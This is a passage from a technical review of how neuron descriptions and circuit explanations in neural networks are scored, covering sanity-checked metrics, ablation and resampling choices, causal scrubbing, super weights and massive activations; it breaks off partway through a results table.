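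Of the 18 metrics that Oikarinen and colleagues tested, five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) and the area under the precision–recall curve. Most failures occurred because the concept was rare. For idealised neurons active on more than 10 per cent of inputs, every metric except recall detected the extra labels. Passing is a minimum requirement, and Oikarinen and colleagues have reservations even about cosine similarity, which depends heavily on a neuron's average activation.

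Even a good metric can fail if the inputs are poorly chosen. Bills and colleagues scored many descriptions on a mixture of top-activating and random excerpts. With this sampling, correlation detected the extra labels for only 60 per cent of real neurons, compared with 99.9 per cent when every input had the same chance of selection. Huang and colleagues explain why, using the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". The mistake can lower the score only if "2001" appears in the scoring set. Because "2001" doesn't activate the neuron, it won't put an excerpt among the top five, and it will rarely appear in five random ones. If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance of catching the mistake is about 0.5 per cent.

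Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the metrics on neurons whose function is known, such as those in a classifier's final layer, by checking whether correct descriptions scored higher than incorrect ones. Correlation did best, with 0.88 out of 1, but its score fell to 0.66 with the mixed sampling.

### Statistical guarantees for descriptions

Even a good metric can select the wrong description if the set of inputs is too small. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) address this by treating the search for a description as machine learning in reverse, since it looks for labels that match a neuron in a given network rather than a network that matches given labels. This lets them use the standard theory of how far a result on a sample can differ from the result in general.

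Let $\hat{s}(c)$ be the measured similarity between the neuron and a concept *c* on *n* inputs, and let *s*(*c*) be its true similarity over all inputs of that kind. If accuracy is the metric, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\max_{c \in C}\,|\hat{s}(c) - s(c)| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\log(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where |*C*| is the number of candidate concepts. The proof bounds the error for each concept separately and divides the permitted chance of failure, δ, equally among them. The concept with the highest measured score may be overestimated by this margin and the best concept underestimated by it, so the chosen concept is worse than the best by at most twice the margin. With 10,000 inputs, 1,000 candidates and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.023.

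The margin can be much larger for other metrics. For the area under the ROC curve (the chance that a random input with the concept activates the neuron more than a random input without it), *n* is multiplied by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of inputs that contain the concept. If one input in a thousand contains it, the margin in the same example rises to 0.73, which is too wide to be useful for a score between 0 and 1. For IoU, only inputs with the concept or an active neuron count towards *n*. If the neuron is active on 500 of the 10,000 inputs, the margin is at most 0.10.

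In simulations by Yan and colleagues, accuracy converged fastest, even for rare concepts. But accuracy is one of the metrics that fail both sanity checks, so a tight bound on it helps little in deciding whether a description is right.

Bootstrapping can also measure how much a neuron's description depends on the particular inputs. It draws, say, 100 new datasets of the original size from the original inputs, with replacement, and runs the same description method on each. The procedure then adds the winning concepts to a set, starting with the most frequent, until the set accounts for at least 95 of the 100 runs. The set contains one concept if the description is stable and several if it is unstable. On ResNet-50, Network Dissection, which compares activations with labelled regions of images, produced more stable descriptions than CLIP-Dissect, which uses a model that matches images to text.

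Yan and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability that the set contains the right concept. The proof assumes that the right concept is among the candidates and that its true similarity exceeds every other candidate's by a fixed margin. An experimenter can rarely verify either condition. The proof also treats the runs as independent trials, although they all reuse the same inputs, so an unrepresentative dataset could produce the same wrong answer in every run.

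These guarantees concern the similarity between a concept and a neuron's activations. Yan and colleagues call this similarity faithfulness, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the neuron. Their motivating example is a chest X-ray classifier with a neuron that supposedly detects lung opacity but in fact responds to markings specific to one hospital. With suitable candidate concepts and enough images, their method could reveal that the neuron responds to the markings, but not whether the pneumonia diagnosis depends on that neuron.

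### Ablation scoring

Bills and colleagues also devised a score based on intervention. The experimenter reruns the model with the neuron's real activation replaced by the one predicted from the description, and compares the resulting change in output with the change caused by mean masking. In the version that Oikarinen and Weng use for image classifiers, the score is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\sum_x |L_{\text{sim}}(x) - L(x)|}{\sum_x |L_{\text{mean}}(x) - L(x)|},$$

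where *L*(*x*) is the intact model's loss on input *x*, and the other two losses are those with the simulated activation and with the mean. Bills and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, in place of the difference in loss. A perfect simulation scores 1, and one that is no better than the mean scores 0.

In the earlier two-cue example, the neuron's value was 11 for one class and 9 for the other. Replacing these values with a description's predictions of 10.5 and 9.5 would shift the network's score by half a point, whereas mean masking shifts it by one point. If we measure damage by that shift, the ablation score is 0.5. The replacement is meant to depend on the input here, because the test measures how much of the neuron's contribution the description preserves.

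For the last block of layers in ResNet-50, the answer was very little. The three existing methods averaged about 0.02 at most.

| Description method | Correlation | Ablation score |
|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.014 |
| Network Dissection | 0.124 | 0.017 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.187 | 0.022 |
| Weighted concepts, dataset labels | 0.292 | 0.043 |
| Weighted concepts, SigLIP labels | 0.377 | 0.073 |

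Bills and colleagues had found the same in GPT-2 XL, where most descriptions scored close to zero on randomly chosen text.

These scores look worse than they are. When the correlation is ρ, even the best rescaling of the simulated activations leaves errors whose standard deviation is √(1 − ρ²) times that of the neuron's activations. If damage is proportional to the error, the ablation score should be about 1 − √(1 − ρ²). This formula gives 0.044 and 0.074 for the two weighted-concept methods, almost exactly the measured values, but it is somewhat too low for the older methods. For small correlations it is close to ρ²/2, which is consistent with the quadratic relationship Oikarinen and Weng found between the two scores.

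The ablation score in this experiment therefore mostly measures again, on a stricter scale, how well the description predicts activations. It also doesn't measure the neuron's importance. The formula divides by the damage that mean masking does, so a neuron with almost no effect on the output could still score 1.

### Two tests of GPT-2 XL descriptions

Huang and colleagues checked the GPT-2 XL descriptions in both ways. For the observational test, they sampled 300 descriptions with a simulation score of at least 0.8, which only the top 0.6 per cent reached. GPT-3.5 listed words or phrases that fitted each description and wrote sentences containing them. The researchers also searched a large body of text for other strings on which the neuron was active, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the description covered them.

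The neurons were active on 64 per cent of the strings their descriptions covered, and the descriptions covered 50 per cent of the strings that activated the neurons. The average F1 score was 0.56, compared with zero when the researchers paired descriptions with random neurons. The simulation score did not predict which of these descriptions would do better, although all of their simulation scores fell in a narrow range near the top.

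Some of the errors follow a pattern. The neuron described as "days of the week" also activated on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and it did not activate on days unless they followed "on". Another neuron, described as responding to small or minor changes, was about equally active on big or major ones. Because the test counts any activation above zero, a description that is right about strong activations still loses marks for being wrong about weak ones. This standard is demanding, but Oikarinen and Weng's finding that lower activations also matter gives some reason for it.

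The intervention test used tasks that depend on a concept, such as converting miles to kilometres for numbers, or naming a country's capital for locations. Huang and colleagues used activation patching to insert values from a second prompt into selected neurons, and counted how often the answer changed to match that prompt. They selected neurons by how confidently GPT-4's descriptions linked them to the concept, from the top 1 per cent in the chosen layers up to 100 per cent. For comparison, they patched the same share of random neurons.

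The neurons selected by description had about as much effect as the random ones, except for numbers, where they did somewhat better. A third selection, made up of neurons that were highly active on the concept's tokens and not on others, did much better than both. In the first layer, the top 20 per cent of these neurons produced 80 per cent of the full effect. This selection had the advantage of using activations on the test inputs themselves. Still, its success shows that the intervention could detect relevant neurons, so it is hard to blame the procedure for the descriptions' failure. Huang and colleagues found no task in which replacing a single neuron changed the answer as predicted.

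### A positive result and its controls

Masking described neurons had a much larger effect in *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification* (Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek, 2024), which explained decisions of ResNet18, a small image classifier. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a prediction backwards through the network, identified the ten neurons that contributed most. MILAN supplied a phrase describing each neuron, and GPT-4 turned the phrases into a paragraph that also stated where in the image the neurons were active.

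Annotators read the paragraph and used a list of MILAN's phrases to select up to five neurons. Masking these neurons changed the predicted class in 66 per cent of cases and lowered its probability by 0.34 on average. When the annotators used explanations from two other methods, masking changed the class in 20 and 19 per cent of cases.

Those two methods were the only control. One is an image captioner that doesn't examine the classifier, so its captions gave annotators little guidance about which neurons to choose. Wojciechowski and colleagues do not report masking random neurons, and they do not state which value replaced the masked activations. Relevance propagation favours strongly active neurons, so if the replacement was zero, masking these neurons could do unusual damage whatever they represent. A matched random control could have shown how much of the damage came from this effect.

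The experiment is also a weak test of whether the descriptions are right. An annotator who reads that the model detected water will look for the neuron labelled "water", and can find it even if the label is wrong, because the paragraph and the list use the same labels. The masking mainly confirms that relevance propagation found influential neurons and that readers could identify them from the text. The prompt also told GPT-4 to leave out descriptions unrelated to the predicted class. This makes the text more plausible but can make it less faithful by hiding influential neurons with unexpected descriptions.

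### Why the two kinds of check disagree

A description that predicts activations well may be accurate even if masking the neuron changes nothing. The model may not use the neuron in the task under test, other neurons may carry the same information, or later layers may compensate for the loss. If masking a neuron does great damage but its description predicts activations poorly, the neuron may matter but have the wrong description, or the replacement value may have caused the damage.

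The GPT-2 XL results probably have more than one cause. The descriptions were often wrong about activations, and selecting neurons by a wrong description is close to selecting them at random. But even the neurons selected by their activity had an effect only in large groups, which suggests that many neurons carry each concept and no single one is necessary. Huang and colleagues could see both problems because they compared several selections under the same intervention. With only one selection, a null result could have come from the descriptions, redundancy or the way they replaced the activations.

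### Removing the concept from the input

An experimenter can avoid inserting artificial activations by changing the input. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) does this to check labels for neurons in vision models. To find a label, a language model proposes a concept and an image generator produces five pictures of it. The neuron's average activation on the pictures is the concept's score, and the language model uses that score to propose a better concept. After ten rounds and a final attempt at a more general label, the highest-scoring concept becomes the neuron's label.

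The labels did very well on a benchmark built from generated images, with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.95. On real images, the correlation between a neuron's activation and the image's similarity to the label averaged only about 0.05, though this was the best result among the methods compared. Zaigrajew and colleagues added the correlation measurement partly because the benchmark's metrics do not pass both sanity checks.

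For the causal check, Zaigrajew and colleagues used an image-editing model to remove the labelled object from a photograph while preserving the rest of the scene, then measured the neuron's activation again. Removing a volcano reduced the activation of one ResNet-50 neuron almost to zero, and removing a steam train did the same for another. The network processes a complete image each time, so no neuron has a value that conflicts with the rest of its layer. However, the edited image may itself be unusual. They note that the editor sometimes failed to remove the object or introduced artefacts, which makes it unclear whether the label or the edit is at fault. Removing a different object of similar size from the same photograph would help to distinguish these explanations.

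The test measures the neuron's own activation, so it can show that the object activates the neuron, but not that the classifier uses the neuron. Wojciechowski and colleagues also changed the input, but they measured the classifier's answer. Annotators used white rectangles to cover the parts of the image that an explanation mentioned, up to half of the total area. The predicted class changed in 88 per cent of cases, compared with 50 and 60 per cent for the other two explanation methods. After covering, 78 per cent of the neurons that the method listed as influential were different from those listed before.

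Neither experiment traces the effect from the object through a particular neuron to the classifier's answer. To do that, an experimenter could remove the object and then use activation patching to restore only the neuron's original value. If the original answer returned, this would be evidence that the neuron carries information about the object to the output.

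## Experiments that change how the masking is done

A faithfulness score depends on the masking procedure as well as on the model and the explanation. To find out how much the procedure matters, researchers have retested published circuits with the details of the masking changed. Most of these circuits consist of attention heads and MLP blocks, but testing a set of neurons involves the same choices.

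### Six choices and three published circuits

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) identified six choices about how to do the masking. They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made all six choices the same way.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, attention heads and MLP blocks, neurons, or learned features |
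| Component | A node (a unit's whole output), an edge (what one unit passes to one other), or a full path from input to output |
| Replacement value | Zero, the mean, noise, or a value from another input |
| Token positions | Every position, or only particular ones |
| Direction | Remove information from a normal run, or restore it in a run on an altered prompt |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

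Suppose that head A sends information to heads B and C, but a circuit includes only the connection from A to B. Masking nodes leaves A unchanged, so C still receives A's real output, whereas masking edges gives C a replacement value and only B receives the real one. The direction matters for a similar reason, because restoring A's original value in a run on an altered prompt also sends that value to C, outside the circuit.

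Miller and colleagues then retested three circuits. The best known is the manual circuit for the name task in GPT-2 small. Its discoverers masked the heads outside it with mean values, which preserved 87 per cent of the intact model's logit difference. But they had described the circuit as a set of edges. When Miller and colleagues masked edges instead, the typical score rose to nearly 150 per cent, so the circuit alone gave the right name a larger logit advantage than the whole model did. Resampling gave lower scores than mean masking, though for edges the difference could have been due to chance. Scores also fell when the masking was the same at every token position and ignored the positions specified in the circuit's description.

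The score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. The 87 per cent is the circuit's average logit difference divided by the model's average. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives a substantially higher figure. Suppose the model's logit difference is 1 on one prompt and 5 on another, and the circuit's is 2 on the first and 4 on the second. Both averages are 3, so the score is 100 per cent. The scores for the individual prompts are 200 and 80 per cent, which average 140 per cent.

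The individual scores also varied widely. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of per cent. Scores that large can occur when the model gives the two names nearly equal probability, because the divisor is then close to zero. A circuit can therefore have a good average score even if it is too strong on some prompts and too weak on others, so Miller and colleagues recommend evaluating the worst case as well.

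The docstring circuit, found in a four-layer model without MLP blocks, predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation. Its discoverers resampled the nodes outside it and found that it was right on 58 per cent of prompts, compared with 56 per cent for the intact model. When Miller and colleagues masked edges instead, mean masking gave a much higher score than resampling. Keeping edges only at the token positions in the circuit's description lowered the score sharply, though it had raised the name circuit's score. This suggests that important parts of the docstring circuit operate at positions its description leaves out.

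The last circuit, in Pythia 2.8B, recalls which of three sports a famous athlete plays. Its accuracy fell to 0 per cent with resampling, well below the 33 per cent expected from guessing, but was far higher with mean masking. The resampled values came from athletes who play a different sport, so they supplied a wrong answer as well as removing the right one. Miller and colleagues do not think this refutes the circuit, because its discoverers wanted to find where the model recalls the fact, not every component involved.

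### Whether the procedure defines the task

Miller and colleagues conclude that the masking procedure partly defines the task a circuit has to perform. Their clearest evidence comes from a tiny transformer. A compiler called Tracr generated its weights from a known program, which outputs, at each position, the share of tokens so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5.

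One edge runs from the input to an attention head in the second layer, and the model uses it only for the position of each token. Zero masking removes this information, so the edge has to be in the circuit. Resampling replaces it with the positions from another input, which are the same, so the circuit doesn't need the edge.

This difference had distorted an earlier comparison of three methods for finding circuits automatically. The methods searched with resampling, but the researchers scored them against the edges needed under zero masking. Miller and colleagues instead scored them against the edges needed under resampling. They also adapted two of the methods to mask edges rather than nodes, and all three then recovered the circuit perfectly.

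For the name task, they recommend zero masking if the circuit should include the computation that decides a name comes next, and mean masking if it should cover only the choice of name. Mean masking leaves the first computation out of the test because every prompt used to compute the average calls for a name, so the average preserves that information. Like zero masking, an average over general text would remove most of this information, but without setting units to an arbitrary zero.

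Faithfulness is still a matter of fact in the Tracr case. The edge carries information that the program needs, and that information does not differ between inputs. Both statements are true of the network, and the two tests seem to conflict only if researchers don't specify which statement they are testing. The choice between nodes and edges can be settled in a similar way, since Miller and colleagues hold that the test should match how the circuit is described.

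But a fuller statement does not explain all the variation in scores. Mean masking and resampling over the same prompts both remove what varies between prompts and keep what is constant, yet they gave different scores for all three circuits. These differences depend on how the network responds to an average value or to a specific wrong value. Researchers who claim that a model performs a task with certain components are rarely making a claim about those responses. If reasonable replacement values give very different scores, the claim may be too broad, or some of the tests may be measuring spoofing.

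Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) deal with the problem in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, by standardising the replacement values, which they take from fixed altered versions of each test input. They agree that the altered input largely defines the task. For example, if it contains a random name, the task becomes preferring the right name to a random one.

Standardising makes scores comparable, but it favours methods that search with the same replacement as the test. On the name task in GPT-2 small, the benchmark measured how far circuits of many sizes departed from the model's behaviour, where 0 is ideal and random circuits score 0.75. One search method scored 0.03 with altered inputs, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with fitted constants. Mueller and colleagues expected altered inputs to do best because they made the search more like the test. On a model trained to contain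 a known circuit, the same method identified the right edges slightly better with means (0.78, where 1 is perfect) and fitted constants (0.77) than with altered inputs (0.73). This difference is small and comes from a single model, but it suggests that the large gap on the name task is partly due to the match between search and test.

### Causal scrubbing and the case for resampling

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) uses the hypothesis being tested to choose the replacement values. A hypothesis about a network implies that certain activations can be swapped without changing the network's behaviour. For example, if a unit computes only whether a number is greater than 3, its value for the input 5 should work equally well when the input is 8. If a unit is irrelevant under the hypothesis, its value from any input should work. The experimenter makes all the swaps that the hypothesis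 permits, and a large increase in loss over the intact model's is evidence against the hypothesis.

The method's developers gave three reasons for preferring resampling to zeros or means. First, a constant may not resemble any value the unit naturally takes. Second, a constant can shift the output in a way unrelated to the unit's role. If holding an irrelevant module at its mean happens to raise a numerical prediction, masking that module will seem to do harm on data where the model guesses too high and to help where it guesses too low. Third, a constant removes variation the network may respond to. A model trained with dropout might have a spare module that takes over when the main one outputs nothing. Zeroing the main module would then seem harmless, whereas a resampled value would not activate the spare and would show how much the model relied on the main one.

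These are good reasons to distrust constants, but resampled values are not neutral either. In the sports circuit, they pushed the model towards a wrong answer, and Grant and colleagues' theorem shows that mixing natural values from different inputs can create unnatural combinations. The developers also left open whether all the irrelevant units should take their values from one other input or each from a different one. They regard these as tests of slightly different hypotheses. Using separate inputs makes the test stricter but breaks more of the natural correlations between units.

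*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* reports tests of the method on small computations with known structure. The method worked well on a computation that added four digits, where correct descriptions of the order of addition had a loss of zero and the loss rose as the descriptions got more steps wrong. In other cases, a false description passed.

One such computation adds up a list but always gets a total 2 too high, so its average absolute error is 2. The last entry in the list is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Under the false hypothesis that this entry doesn't matter, the experimenter may replace it with the last entry of another list. Half the time the replacement is the same and the error stays at 2. A quarter of the time +1 becomes −1, which cancels the computation's mistake and gives an error of 0. In the remaining quarter −1 becomes +1 and the error is 4. The average is still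 2, so the false hypothesis gets a perfect score.

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* recommends looking at the loss on individual inputs, where the errors of 0 and 4 would be obvious. Squaring the errors would also help, because the average squared error would rise from 4 to 6. Comparing the new outputs with the computation's original outputs instead of the correct answers would help too, since half of the outputs change by 2. This kind of cancellation can happen only if the model makes mistakes, because swaps cannot improve on perfect answers.

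Causal scrubbing also cannot distinguish between two algorithms that produce the same outputs on the test inputs, even if they differ on other inputs. For example, the hypothesis that part of a network sorts a list passes whether that part uses Quicksort or Mergesort. The full method can take a lot of compute because it treats every path from input to output separately, and Miller and colleagues note that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

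### A neuron's most common value

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, propose replacing a neuron's activation with the value it takes most often. They divide the range of activations into narrow bins and use the midpoint of the fullest one. They suggest that a neuron has a resting value and departs from it when the input contains something relevant. Unlike the mean, the most common value cannot fall in the gap between two peaks in the distribution of activations.

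They tested the idea on neurons inside attention heads, masking a random half of them in each of four models. The intact Mistral 7B, a language model, predicted the next token correctly 60.1 per cent of the time. After masking, its accuracy was 51.3 per cent when the masked neurons were set to their most common value, 49.7 with the mean, 48.0 with zero, and between 18 and 27 with resampling. The most common value did not always do best. In an image model, the three constants gave statistically indistinguishable results. In RoBERTa, another language model, accuracy with 90 per cent of the neurons masked was 11.2 per cent with zero and 6.4 per cent with the most common value.

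Resampling may have done so badly because the values came from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text, not from prompts for the same task. Most of the neurons were centred on zero, which explains why the three constants often gave similar results. Pochinkov and colleagues show that using the most common value can reduce the damage from masking random neurons, but they do not test whether it shows more accurately what particular neurons do. Li and Janson's optimal constant is chosen to minimise the loss, so the most common value cannot do less damage by that measure.

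### One result under three replacement values

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, asked whether language models use different circuits for rare and common words. In their main task, the model is given a random sequence of words, followed by a repeat of its beginning, and must give the word that came next the first time. They searched for circuits in five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using words from four frequency bands and a mixed control set.

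The circuits for different bands contained different edges. To test whether these differences mattered, the researchers took the edges common to all five conditions and added those found for only one. If the added edges were specialised, they should have helped mainly on the band where the search had found them. With resampling, they helped almost equally on every band. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and by 73.3 points on the others. The advantage on their own band was less than 3 points in every model, but statistically significant in all five (p ≤ 0.028). The researchers then repeated the test with zero and mean masking.

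| Model | Own-band advantage, resampling (points) | Zero | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Pythia-160m | 2.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-410m | 1.6 | −0.1 | 6.8 |
| Pythia-1b | 2.8 | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 2.3 | 0.1 | 4.8 |

Zero masking seems to eliminate the advantage in most of the models, but it set 71 to 95 per cent of the edges to zero, which reduced accuracy to below 0.4 per cent in the models with at least 410 million parameters. Models with such low accuracy cannot show a two-point advantage, even if one exists. In the smallest model, adding the edges lowered accuracy under zero masking. Only the result for Pythia-160m gives much reason to think that the advantage came from resampling.

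Under mean masking, the circuits could still do some of the task, with accuracies between 14 and 68 per cent. The advantage was no longer significant in any model (p ≥ 0.093), but in the three largest models it was at least twice as large as under resampling. These figures are hard to interpret because the baseline, which consists of the edges common to all conditions, had an accuracy of at most 0.5 per cent in those three models. When the researchers added a fifth band of very rare words, the p-value under mean masking fell to 0.041 in two models, but they call that analysis exploratory.

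Bayat Makou and colleagues interpret the small advantage in the copying results as a product of resampling rather than genuine specialisation. Their results do not establish this, because an effect can lose statistical significance without disappearing. They make the same point about a smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement, where Pythia-410m had an advantage of 1.9 points under resampling and 0.2 under zero masking, but a direct comparison found no reliable difference between the two (p = 0.22). The copying advantage may be an artefact, or it may be a real but small effect that the other two procedures could not measure well.

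Their broader finding, that circuits with different edges do nearly the same job, has better support. Under mean masking, the added edges gave other bands 66 to 96 per cent of the benefit they gave their own, compared with 81 to 97 per cent under resampling. The procedure can detect specialisation. In six small transformers trained to follow two different rules, the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

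Whether the researchers masked nodes or edges had a much larger effect on how good a circuit looked. In Pythia-1.4b, the edges common to all conditions reached only 12 per cent accuracy alone. When the researchers also kept every other outgoing edge of the same components, accuracy rose to 97 per cent. A test that masked only whole components would therefore have made a very incomplete set of edges look almost sufficient.

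### Matching the replacement to the claim

A claim about what a model does in general should hold under more than one reasonable replacement value. A narrower claim may need to be tested with a particular value, because each value removes different information.

| Replacement value | What it removes | What it keeps | How it can mislead | Claim it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything the unit carries, including its usual level | Nothing from the unit | Zero may be an extreme value, and the whole model may collapse | The model needs the unit to produce the behaviour from scratch |
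| Mean over task prompts | What differs between the prompts | What the prompts share, such as the need for a name | The unit may never take its average value | The unit helps to choose between answers within the task |
| Mean over general text | What differs between prompts, and most of the task's context | The unit's usual level | Later layers may treat the prompt as a different kind of text | The unit helps the model to recognise the task |
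| Most common value | The unit's response to the current input | Its resting value | A unit may have several peaks, or no clear resting value | Departures from the resting value matter |
| Value from a random task prompt | Information about the current prompt | The unit's natural range of values | It may favour a particular wrong answer or conflict with other units | The unit's value makes no difference to the task |
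| Value from a matched prompt | The difference between the two prompts | Everything the two prompts share | It misses units that matter equally for both prompts | The unit carries that particular difference |
| Value from an input that the hypothesis treats as equivalent | Details that the hypothesis calls irrelevant | The property that the unit supposedly computes | Errors may cancel, and a different algorithm may pass | The unit computes a stated property and nothing else that matters |
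| Optimal constant | Information about the current input | A level fitted to do the least damage | It may activate a mechanism that the intact model does not use | The model could perform the task without the unit |

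## Separating a unit's role from general damage in fragile models

When a model collapses whichever units the experimenter masks, even a well-chosen replacement value helps little, because masking the wrong units lowers performance about as much as masking the right ones. Some models are this fragile because the whole network depends on a few units, or even a single weight, and a large masked set can easily include one of them.

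### Single weights and small groups of units

The usual measure of general damage is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely ones. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) measured perplexity after setting one to six individual weights to zero. Mengxia Yu and colleagues had earlier located these "super weights" in the matrices that project the MLP's hidden values back to the residual stream.

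| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 | 47,951 | 60.6% | 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 | 42,024 | 73.3% | 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 | 3,543 | 81.9% | 34.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 8.08 | infinite | 80.3% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 7.44 | infinite | 80.8% | 25.1% |

The accuracy figures are for ARC-Easy, a set of four-option school science questions, so guessing scores about 25 per cent. OLMo-7B still answered most of them correctly even though its perplexity had risen more than 4,000-fold. A model that only has to pick the most likely of four given answers can still do well after damage that ruins its prediction of ordinary text.

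In five other models, including two from the Llama 3.2 family, zeroing the two largest weights in the same kind of matrix had no measurable effect. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the phenomenon is not universal. But they may have missed the critical weights, because they chose weights by size, whereas Yu and colleagues looked for weights that cause spikes in activation.

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, found that setting a few units to zero can greatly raise a language model's perplexity. They added noise to a model's embedded input and ranked units by how much their activations changed. They then zeroed the top-ranked units one after another until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. In the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, zeroing four units raised perplexity from below 20 to 1.6 million and 380,000, respectively. In Gemma 7B,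 zeroing three units raised it from 10 to about 6 × 10²¹. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was less fragile, and zeroing 28 units raised its perplexity from 9 to about 800.

The collapse can be sudden. When Qin and colleagues asked a 70-billion-parameter model for the capital of France, the probability of "Paris" was 0.74 with one critical unit masked, 0.46 with two, and 0.000005 with all three. An experimenter who masked each unit alone might conclude that all three are dispensable, and one who masked them cumulatively might attribute the whole effect to the last.

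Qin and colleagues' method favours units with large activations because it ranks units by the absolute size of the change. They say they ruled out the possibility that the critical units are merely outliers in scale. Still, zero is an extreme replacement for a normally large value, and their results do not show how much damage a milder replacement would do.

### Indispensable units that carry no information

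In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared setting one kind of outlier to zero with a milder replacement. These outliers are individual values in the residual stream that are above 100 and roughly a thousand or more times the median. LLaMA2-7B has at most four of them on a typical input, in two fixed dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

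Sun and colleagues changed these values only in the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the network run as usual. Setting them to zero made LLaMA2-7B's perplexity infinite and reduced its average accuracy on five tasks from 69.0 to 36.8 per cent. Setting them to their mean left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.9 per cent. In LLaMA2-13B, setting them to zero raised perplexity from 4.88 to 5,729, while setting them to their mean left it at 4.88.

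Setting the values to their mean is harmless because they hardly vary. In LLaMA2-7B the two largest average about 2,557 and −1,507 across texts, with standard deviations of 141 and 83. They act as a bias, a constant that later layers rely on regardless of the input. In the terms used earlier, their deletion effect is close to zero and nearly all the damage is spoofing. Because these values are almost the same on every text, they cannot represent years, verbs or any other concept, even if the model fails badly without them.

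Layer normalisation helps explain why setting the two massive activations to zero does so much harm. LLaMA2-7B has 4,096 entries in the residual stream at each token, and these two alone give a root mean square of about 46, while most other entries are below 1. Without them, normalisation divides by a much smaller root mean square, so the remaining entries reach the next block many times larger than usual. Zeroing them also affects later attention heads, because those heads normally attend mostly to the tokens that carry the massive activations.

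Earlier work described another kind of large value, the outlier dimension, which is large at many tokens rather than at one or two. Sun and colleagues found 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of them contained a massive activation. Their result for mean replacement therefore does not automatically extend to outlier dimensions.

Super weights also seem to behave the same way whatever the text is about. When Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 text samples through OLMo-1B, the same nine weights produced the largest activation spikes in every sample. Training on ARC-Easy reduced accuracy to about 25 per cent when they trained only the weights they had singled out, but raised it from 60.7 to 64.2 per cent when they trained 4,096 random weights in the same matrices. They ran that comparison with only one random seed.

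A false explanation can easily pass a test of necessity if the masked set includes a critical unit, one the whole model depends on. Suppose a researcher claims that 200 units represent years, and one of them is a critical unit with a nearly constant value. Setting all 200 to zero will ruin the model's handling of dates, along with everything else it does. Replacing the critical unit with its mean, or leaving it out of the masked set, would show whether the other 199 matter for years.

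### An audit of seven ranking methods

In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested methods that rank a model's parts by importance. They use "neuron" to mean a row of a weight matrix, which holds the weights that compute one output of a linear layer. They masked a neuron by setting its weights and bias to zero, which fixes that output at zero on every input.

The effect of zeroing a row depends on the matrix. In these models, each hidden value in an MLP block is the product of two numbers, one from a "gate" matrix and one from an "up" matrix, so zeroing the row for either number switches that unit off. Zeroing a row of the "down" matrix instead removes everything the block adds to one dimension of the residual stream. Eswar and colleagues ranked all of these rows together with those of the attention matrices. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,376,256 such rows, so a 30 per cent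 mask removes about 413,000.

They compared seven ways of scoring a row:

- Random assigns arbitrary scores.
- Magnitude uses the average absolute weight in the row.
- Wanda multiplies each weight by the typical size of the input it receives.
- Mean activation uses the average absolute output.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) traces the prediction backwards through the network.
- Integrated gradients (IG) averages the gradient along a path from a zero baseline to the real input.
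- Consensus averages the LRP and IG ranks.

The last three are attribution methods, which trace a row's importance from its effect on the model's output. The data-based methods computed their scores from 128 short passages. Eswar and colleagues then masked either the lowest-ranked or the highest-ranked rows and measured perplexity on other text. If the ranking is good, masking the lowest-ranked rows should do little harm and masking the highest-ranked rows a great deal. They call the difference the validity gap,

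$$\text{Gap}(S,k)=\text{PPL}_{\text{most}}(S,k)-\text{PPL}_{\text{least}}(S,k),$$

where *S* is the ranking method, *k* the percentage of rows masked, and the subscripts indicate whether the mask covers the most or least important rows. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B with 30 per cent of rows masked. The last column is computed from their figures and is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two perplexities.

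| Method | Rank correlation, 8 against 128 passages | Perplexity, least important masked | Perplexity, most important masked | Validity gap | Gap in log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 762,286 | 645,432 | −116,854 | −0.2 |
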